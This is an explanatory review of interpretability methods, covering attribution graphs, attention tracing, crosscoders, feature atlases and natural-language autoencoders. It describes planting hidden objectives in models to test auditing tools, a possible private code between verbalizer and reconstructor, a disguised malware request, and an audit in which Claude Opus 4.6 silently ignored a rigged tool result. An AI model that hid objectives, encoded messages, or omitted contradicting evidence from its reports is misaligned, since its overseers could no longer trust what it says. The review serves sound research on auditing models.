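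In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. The features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in the original model. They had chosen the labels and groups before seeing the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something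 other than a capital.

Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", changed the answer to "Sacramento". This result is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because "Dallas" was still in the prompt and the shortcut still favoured "Austin". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

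Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights fixed. Under these conditions, a direct effect of one feature on another within those layers has to match the graph. Effects beyond those layers are the real test, such as whether suppressing Dallas also weakens "say Austin" and changes the answer. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that other features perform part of the same function or that the dictionary captures the mechanism incompletely.

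### How good the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score is the share of a graph's influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small graph above, the score is 0.7 if all of B's input comes from the prompt. For one prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Graphs for Haiku may well be less complete, since its largest dictionary had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

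Cross-layer transcoders also make explanations shorter. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, and if the model really does this, the shorter explanation leaves it out.

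The graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones, so an analyst has more reason to trust a single edge than a long chain. For pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The researchers also perturbed the original model and its corrected substitute in the same way. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

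Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate could be quite different for an analyst working on less tidy examples. Their published cases are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

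Error nodes are one common reason that tracing fails. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Dictionaries work worst on unusual inputs, where an analyst may most need an explanation.

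A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because these "can't answer" features stay off. The researchers discovered this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of the two. They had to think of the comparison first, which loses part of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

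### Why the model looked where it did

The biggest gap in attribution graphs comes from holding the attention weights constant. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to some other word.

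Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the score that determines each attention weight. Suppose an attention head at one position, the query, is deciding how much to read from another, the key. If x_q and x_k are the activations there, the head's score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where training sets the matrix W. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of features with activities f and directions d, so the score becomes

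score = Σ f_i f_j (d_iᵀ W d_j), summed over query features i and key features j, plus terms for offsets and reconstruction errors.

Each term belongs to a pair of features. If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the product of their directions through W is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. Two positions with 200 active features each have 40,000 pairs for every head, so the researchers sort the pairs by size and inspect the largest.

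Researchers also need to know which head carried the information along an edge. In the original graphs, one edge can combine a huge number of routes. With 30 heads in each layer and the option of bypassing all of them, five layers allow 31⁵ routes, or about 29 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an autoencoder at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head, and they can calculate each head's share of it. However, they give up transcoders. Without them, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so the graph has to rely on gradients for those effects.

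For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the analysis found two steps. When the model first reads "Sally", some heads match features for a first name with features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the word before. They copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and so find "Sally".

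To check the second step, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to compute their attention patterns. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to weaken the features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

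The method also helped explain the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the correct option was B. The original graph showed only that the model had copied the letter "B". The new analysis found features for a correct answer on the tokens for "1945", and attention heads that attend to such features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they report that the results supported the mechanism. They separately trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct to features for the year and the war.

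A large score doesn't guarantee much attention, because the weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If a head gives one word a score of 3 and the only alternative a score of 1, the first word gets a weight of 0.88. If the alternative also scores 3, the weight falls to 0.5, although the explanation of the first word's score hasn't changed. The researchers can inspect the scores of all the positions, but they have no automatic way to find the negative contributions that kept a head from attending to other positions. They also don't explain how the model uses word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts. The community platform Neuronpedia (2026) now lists a tool from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention to circuit graphs.

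### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that similar circuits can be traced without a dictionary. In their subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, they scored the output for a beginning such as "The parents" as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They ranked neurons and autoencoder features on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

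A good circuit should be able to do the task when everything outside it is set to its average value. Arora and colleagues measure this as

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0),

where m is the full model's score, m_0 is the score with everything ablated, and m_C is the score with only the circuit left intact. If these are 5, 1 and 4.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the score then falls to 1.4, the same formula gives 0.1, so the circuit contains most of what the task needs. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

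When they ranked candidates by integrated gradients, the neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than the autoencoder features. The gap closed when they switched to a method called RelP, and about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. Like attribution graphs, RelP holds attention weights and divisors constant during the backward pass. It also corrects for double counting in Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 for both, a total of 24. RelP halves each contribution to 6. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their setup.

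This seems to conflict with *Circuit Tracing*, which found that transcoders of both kinds clearly outperformed neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by setting all those below an activity threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this made the comparison unfair, since it also changed which neurons were available. They are right that the earlier result doesn't settle the matter, but their own comparison used autoencoders instead of transcoders and covered a narrow grammatical task. Neither paper compared a cross-layer transcoder with neurons ranked by attribution on the same model.

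The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach faithfulness above 80%. An analyst could look through 200 neurons but not 100,000 edges.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama trained for chat. Tracing found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the groups in the Haiku study. Because the researchers knew what they were looking for when they chose the 23, the steering results are better evidence than the match. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made it name the capitals of other states. On 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron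 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

### Replications

Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, so their result supports the two-step account of the Dallas prompt from outside Anthropic, with a different model and different units. Other groups have repeated the original method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs, while EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote a joint review with contributors from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. They report that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, also activates Texas features before "say Austin" features and has a direct shortcut. They say the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but error nodes often prevented them from tracing the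 important circuits.

Goodfire chose a task whose mechanism earlier research had described. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Using its graph, Goodfire also found features that promote larger numbers, without the earlier study's hand-designed experiments.

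But the match was only partial. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted numbers above about 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 62 even for a war that started in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. The feature ranked 14th of 137 by influence promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task. The graph contained relevant features, but they looked more like a collection of special cases than the comparison that Hanna and colleagues had described.

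The transcoder may have introduced some of these special cases. Findings about addition conflict in a similar way. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, but attribution graphs show features that look up particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up geometric structures like the helix, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape.

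Goodfire suspects that using a single prompt also distorted its choice of features. A feature that happens to matter for the year 1711 ranks high even if it doesn't matter for other years. Every attribution graph has this limitation because it covers only one prompt. A graph of the model adding 57 and 39 doesn't show how the model adds in general.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to get around this by calculating the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections turned out to be meaningless. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong connections to unrelated features that are rarely or never active at the same time, so those connections have no effect in practice. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together made the results much easier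 to interpret. But this also hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating, because those two are never active together.

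## Grouping explanations across many decisions

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so an analyst who wants to know how a model usually decides has to compare explanations of thousands of decisions. Researchers compute an explanation for each decision, write it as a vector (a list of numbers), cluster similar vectors, and show the analyst an example from each cluster. If 10,000 decisions form eight clusters, the analyst can start with eight explanations.

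Suppose an image classifier labels three photographs "horse", each with a score of 0.9. The animal's shape and a caption in the corner contribute (0.9, 0) to the first score, (0.8, 0.1) to the second and (0.1, 0.8) to the third. The scores are identical, but the third contribution vector is far from the other two because the classifier relied mostly on the caption in that photograph. The average of the three vectors, (0.6, 0.3), doesn't describe any of the decisions.

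### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), an early version of this approach. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.) They studied a neural network and an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models were very accurate at recognizing horses.

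To explain each decision, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels to produce a heatmap. On some horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's score barely changed. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

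Finding the tag this way depends on somebody looking at the right heatmaps. SpRAy instead computes the similarity between every pair of heatmaps in a class, then estimates the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and one weak link of 0.1 between the pairs. The matrix has each heatmap's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative of each pairwise similarity elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10. Each well-separated cluster produces one eigenvalue near zero, so the large gap after the second eigenvalue suggests two clusters.

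Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other signs of riding. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position in the heatmap depends on the photograph's shape. An analyst who counted clusters would mistake this single shortcut for two.

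The researchers also used SpRAy to find a shortcut they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

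The horse summary required human judgement, although Lapuschkin and colleagues describe it as produced without human interaction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that they read the cluster structure from the eigenvalues by hand. Someone also had to recognise what the highlighted pixels showed. The later paper made the method easier to use on large datasets by plotting the results on a two-dimensional map, where an analyst can look for separate groups.

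### Clustering answers by meaning and mechanism

Feature attributions can replace the heatmaps, so that each vector records which features drove a decision instead of which pixels. Marks and colleagues used such attributions to cluster examples from a dataset. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters many possible answers to a single prompt, because the mechanism behind one answer may not apply to another with the same meaning.

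In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues took 300 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. They had the language model Qwen3-8B generate 500 distinct answers to each question, with at most 20 tokens per answer. They described each answer with two vectors. The first, from a separate model called EmbeddingGemma, represents the answer's meaning. The second, an attribution signature, records how strongly features active on the prompt supported the answer.

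The features come from transcoders, and each entry in the signature is for one feature at one layer and one position in the prompt. If h_j is the activity of feature j and an answer has T tokens, its entry is

a_j = (1/T) Σ h_j × (gradient of token t's score with respect to h_j), summed over the answer's tokens t.

A token's score is its logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary, so raising every logit equally does not change the score. A feature's entry is its activity times the gradient of each answer token's score, averaged over the tokens. For example, if a feature has an activity of 2 and the gradients for a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, its entry is (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

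To form the clusters, Cho and colleagues minimise

L = H + β[γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism].

D_meaning is the average squared distance between an answer's meaning vector and the centre of its cluster. D_mechanism is the equivalent for attribution signatures, but it sums absolute differences instead of squaring them, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Both averages give more weight to answers with higher probability under the model. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is cluster k's share of the total weight. It is 0 for a single cluster and grows as the answers spread over more clusters. Together, these quantities form a rate-distortion objective, a concept from data compression. H measures the information needed to store the cluster assignments, and the two D terms measure the detail lost.

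The algorithm starts with all the answers in one cluster. It repeatedly assigns answers to clusters, recalculates the centres, and splits a cluster when the drop in β[γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism] is larger than the rise in H. For example, splitting the initial cluster in half raises H by log 2, or about 0.69. The algorithm also removes clusters that don't reduce the distances enough to offset what they add to H. A larger β gives the distances more weight, so it produces more clusters, while γ is supposed to set the balance between meaning and mechanism.

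Setting γ = 0.5 gives meaning and mechanism equal weights, but at β = 1 mechanism made up about 98% of their weighted sum, because D_meaning averaged 0.18 and D_mechanism averaged 9.15. Meaning vectors have length 1, so D_meaning can't exceed 1, and differences in meaning can lower L by at most 0.5 at this setting. That is always less than the amount that splitting all the answers into equal halves adds to L.

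The different scales also help explain why the method did so well against K-means, the standard clustering algorithm. Cho and colleagues ran K-means separately on the meaning vectors and on the signatures, choosing the number of clusters to match H as closely as possible. Their joint method had the lowest weighted sum of distances in 94% of settings. K-means on the meaning vectors was unlikely to do well because this sum mostly reflects mechanism. K-means on the signatures was at a smaller disadvantage, which came from minimising squared differences when the sum uses absolute ones. With another model, Gemma3-4B-it, K-means on the signatures beat the joint method in four of nine settings.

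### Steering the clusters

Steering is a better test of whether the signatures identify causes. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues chose a representative answer and took the five or ten features with the largest entries in its signature. They changed the activity of those features on the prompt, from removing the supporting features to doubling them, and measured how the scores of the cluster's answers changed. For comparison, they also steered using the signature of a random answer from the same cluster and the signatures of representatives from clusters based on meaning alone.

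The table gives the rank correlation between steering strength and the change in score, as a range over the settings tested. The AmbigQA rows cover runs that selected features by size regardless of sign. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and the experiments used 209 of its questions, on subjects such as law and philosophy.

| Test | Joint clusters | Random answer from the cluster | Meaning-only clusters |
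|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.22 to 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.04 |
| AmbigQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

Clusters based only on meaning didn't identify features that could steer the answers, so similar meaning is a poor guide to a shared cause. The joint clusters usually did identify such features, but choosing a representative answer helped only in the first test. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-4B's answers within a cluster shared at least 93% of their top features on average, so a random answer worked just as well. The approach clearly failed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where removing the features that supposedly supported a cluster raised its score by 4.0 to 5.1 on average.

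Even the successful results are limited, because the score compares an answer's tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, not with the other clusters. Features that make every answer to the question more likely would therefore pass the test without explaining why the model gave one kind of answer rather than another.

The signatures also become less informative as an answer gets longer, because they include only features on the prompt. In a separate check on Qwen3-4B, the answer's earlier tokens contributed about as much as the prompt by the 25th token. Cho and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning in a much smaller model, treating each step as a possible cause of later steps. Steering the first step affected the second in the expected direction, with an average correlation of 0.64, but most pairs that didn't include the first step had correlations near zero.

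### What clusters can hide

A cluster can reflect the style of an answer more than its content. When Qwen3-8B was asked "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", it made up many different answers. At β = 0.5, Cho and colleagues got three clusters: solo artists with the song title in bold, bands with a description, and plainly formatted answers. From these clusters, an analyst would learn mostly about formatting and little about why the model named Gloria Gaynor rather than Dusty Springfield.

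The number of clusters also depends on the analyst's choices. Raising β to 0.75 gave five clusters for the same question, and raising it to 1 gave nine. The band cluster split into one that listed the members of a supergroup and another that described a band's genre. Both shared many of their top features with the original cluster, so the finer clusters are at least related to the coarse ones. But the method does not determine whether the model has three ways of answering the question or nine.

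Rare causes are harder to find because a small group has to be more distinctive to get its own cluster. Suppose two tight groups of answers differ only in meaning, with a squared distance of d² between them. If the smaller group has a share α of the weight, separating them reduces D_meaning by α(1 − α)d² and raises H by −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The split is worthwhile only when βγd² exceeds the increase in H divided by α(1 − α).

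| Share of the smaller group | Minimum βγd² for a split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 |

A group containing one answer in a thousand therefore needs nearly three times the squared distance of a group containing half of them. It may also be missing from the sample, since 500 random draws have only a 39% chance of including any of its answers. Unwanted behaviour is often rare, so this is a serious weakness for anyone using clusters to look for it.

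Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets in which the shortcut nearly always gave the right answer. Several of the methods need labels for the few images where the shortcut fails, so the researchers ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy. They report that SpRAy struggled when the groups were very unequal in size or the relevant features were complex. Even so, they know of no broadly suitable alternative other than labelling the images by hand.

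Clustering across different prompts can also separate decisions that use the same mechanism. The questions that ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the capital of the state containing Oakland require the same two steps, but their attribution vectors may share few features because the states and capitals differ. Clustering would then sort the questions by topic, and the analyst would have to notice that the two clusters have the same structure.

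The example shown for each cluster can also be unrepresentative. Cho and colleagues multiply each answer's distance from the cluster's centre by its probability, then choose the answer with the smallest product. An answer with a probability of 0.2 and a distance of 3 has a product of 0.6, so it would be chosen over one with a probability of 0.8 and a distance of 1, whose product is 0.8. The analyst may therefore see an unlikely answer from the edge of the cluster. Showing several examples, including some chosen at random, would reduce this risk.

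### Comparing two models

An analyst may also want to know what changed between two models, such as a base model and the chatbot trained from it. Comparing separate dictionaries is unreliable because two training runs can produce different features even for the same model. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It takes both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list of feature activities, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder.

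Each feature has one direction for each model. If a feature's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. Researchers sort the features by this difference in length and inspect the extremes, without having to guess what training changed.

Early crosscoders used an L1 penalty proportional to a feature's activity times the sum of its two lengths, which can make shared features look specific to one model. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If λ = 0.4 and the activity is fixed, training chooses the base length b by minimising

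(2 × (0.1 − b))² + 0.4 × 2b.

This is smallest at b = 0. The feature then seems absent from the base model, although the base model uses it weakly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this complete shrinkage.

Another artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has length 1 in both models and an activity of 1. A single shared feature has an L1 penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model, have the same total penalty, so L1 does not favour the shared feature.

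The paper reports signs of both artefacts in a comparison of a base model with its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but many of them appeared to be present in the base model's activations. Some had an exact counterpart among the base-only features, pointing in the same direction.

The paper's solution is BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature activations across a batch of tokens. Two separate features use up two of these places, while a single shared feature would use one, and no penalty shrinks the lengths. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed almost no sign of either artefact. It also found far fewer chat-only features at first glance, so the number of differences a crosscoder finds is a bad measure of its quality.

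### Reference feature atlases

Comparing a third model would require training another crosscoder. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one dictionary of 65,536 features, called an atlas, on a panel of models and reuse it for each new model. To add a model, they run the panel on some text to get the atlas's feature activities z, then fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activation h from z. The features and their descriptions stay the same.

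This gives the analyst two things to inspect. The first is how strongly the new model uses each existing feature, measured by the length of that feature's direction in D. The second is the remainder,

r = h − Dz,

which contains whatever the matrix couldn't predict from the panel. Wu and Che train a separate sparse autoencoder on r to look for features that the panel lacks.

They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left Mistral out of one atlas and Qwen out of the other, so that each could serve as a new model. The table gives the share of variance in each model's activations that the atlas did not explain.

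| Model | Model in the panel | Model left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 |

More than half of the remainder, which Wu and Che treat as structure outside the panel, may be variance that the atlas fails to capture in any model, since it misses 35% of Mistral's variance and 53% of Qwen's even when they are in the panel. A feature found in the remainder might therefore be common to all five models, so the analyst should look for it in the others before calling it specific to one.

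Feature strengths are also easy to misread. In one atlas, a feature for phishing and other deceptive requests had a strength of 0.13 in Qwen and between 0.46 and 0.74 in the other models. The difference may have nothing to do with safety or with how well Qwen recognises harmful requests, because Qwen's strength was nearly as low (0.14) for a feature about robots and futuristic technology.

Wu and Che tested the method on a known difference by training Mistral and Qwen to pursue three planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, advocating Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and inserting praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective than on ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three on each model). On Mistral, the best relevant feature had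 an average rank of 12 in an ordinary autoencoder and 9 in a crosscoder. They did not train these alternatives on Qwen.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the atlas. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, while the remainder's autoencoder for the Mistral dessert objective trained on about 17,000 token positions. More than half of those positions came from transcripts in which the model promoted the dessert. An autoencoder trained on the full activations from the same transcripts might also have ranked the objective first. The ranking also required transcripts that already showed the behaviour, which an analyst looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have.

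Wu and Che then steered against the top six remaining features. At the strongest setting, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of responses to zero. It remained absent from ordinary responses, but that doesn't mean those responses stayed useful, and the researchers acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

They also examined Qwen without planting anything. The remainder contained a group of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Steering against these features reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, on subjects such as mathematics and cooking, were essentially unchanged.

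This is reasonable evidence that the features influence Qwen's political answers, though each result is based on only 20 prompts and an automated scoring rule. It is weaker evidence that the framing is unusual among language models. Wu and Che describe the four panel models as Western-trained and note that a panel with models closer to Qwen might absorb the same features. A bias shared by the whole panel would also look normal, so an atlas can't replace examining a model on its own.

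## Translating activations directly into text

A dictionary or an atlas can describe an activation only in terms of the features already in that dictionary or atlas. Another approach is to feed the activation to a language model and train that model to describe it in ordinary prose. A sentence can express a combination that no single feature covers, and an analyst can read it without first working out what each feature means. But the describing model is also a large neural network, and it can add things that the activation doesn't contain.

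### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes a model trained to play Taboo, which has to lead the user to the word "tree" without using it. An oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

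Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In one widely used dataset, by Pan and colleagues, each conversation opens with an instruction that sets some property, such as that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives only activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions whose answers follow from that instruction. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe also includes yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting the text before or after a run of activations.

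An oracle answers only what the analyst asks, so the analyst must already suspect something. The question can also suggest its answer. If asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activation much. Even a correct answer can mislead, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and infer the answer from that text, as any reader could. The answer then doesn't show that the original model had drawn the conclusion.

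### Training on reconstruction alone

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that explains activations without needing questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) keeps the overall design of a sparse autoencoder but replaces the list of features with English text. The system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the explanation alone.

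To feed the activation h to the verbalizer, the researchers put it into a fixed prompt in place of one token's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents a token at the first layer. The reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map with an offset. If z is the explanation, the loss is

L = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor, and the average runs over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

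FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and that the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A fresh copy of the model has not been trained on middle-layer activations in the place of tokens, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. Then they train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

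The verbalizer is then trained by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three explanations have errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the third is better than the group's average, so training makes explanations like it more likely and explanations like the first less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting behaviour. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems.

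The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text did turn to gibberish while the FVE went up. To check the finished systems for such a code, the researchers shuffled the explanations' bullet points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

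The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so applying it to a whole transcript is impractical if the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### The ignored tool result

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes disregarded a tool's result when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Its instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to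 report results accurately.

This could have happened because the model noticed the error and decided to hide it, misread the output, or never used it. The natural language explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and drew on this stored answer when it replied. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

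They then checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, attention heads read from both the early result and the tool's output, but the early result had the stronger influence. This supports the part of the account about the calculation, but the reading of the deception passages still rests on the explanations alone.

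A second case shows the advantage of a method that needs no questions. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the explanations well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and they later found such data. It's hard to see what question would have led an analyst with an oracle to the same idea.

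### Editing an explanation

If an explanation captures something the model uses, changing the explanation should offer a way to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a rabbit that earlier researchers had used to study planning. At the end of the first line, before Opus 4.6 had written any of the second, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two activations it produced. Then they steered the model with this difference at the line break only:

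h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

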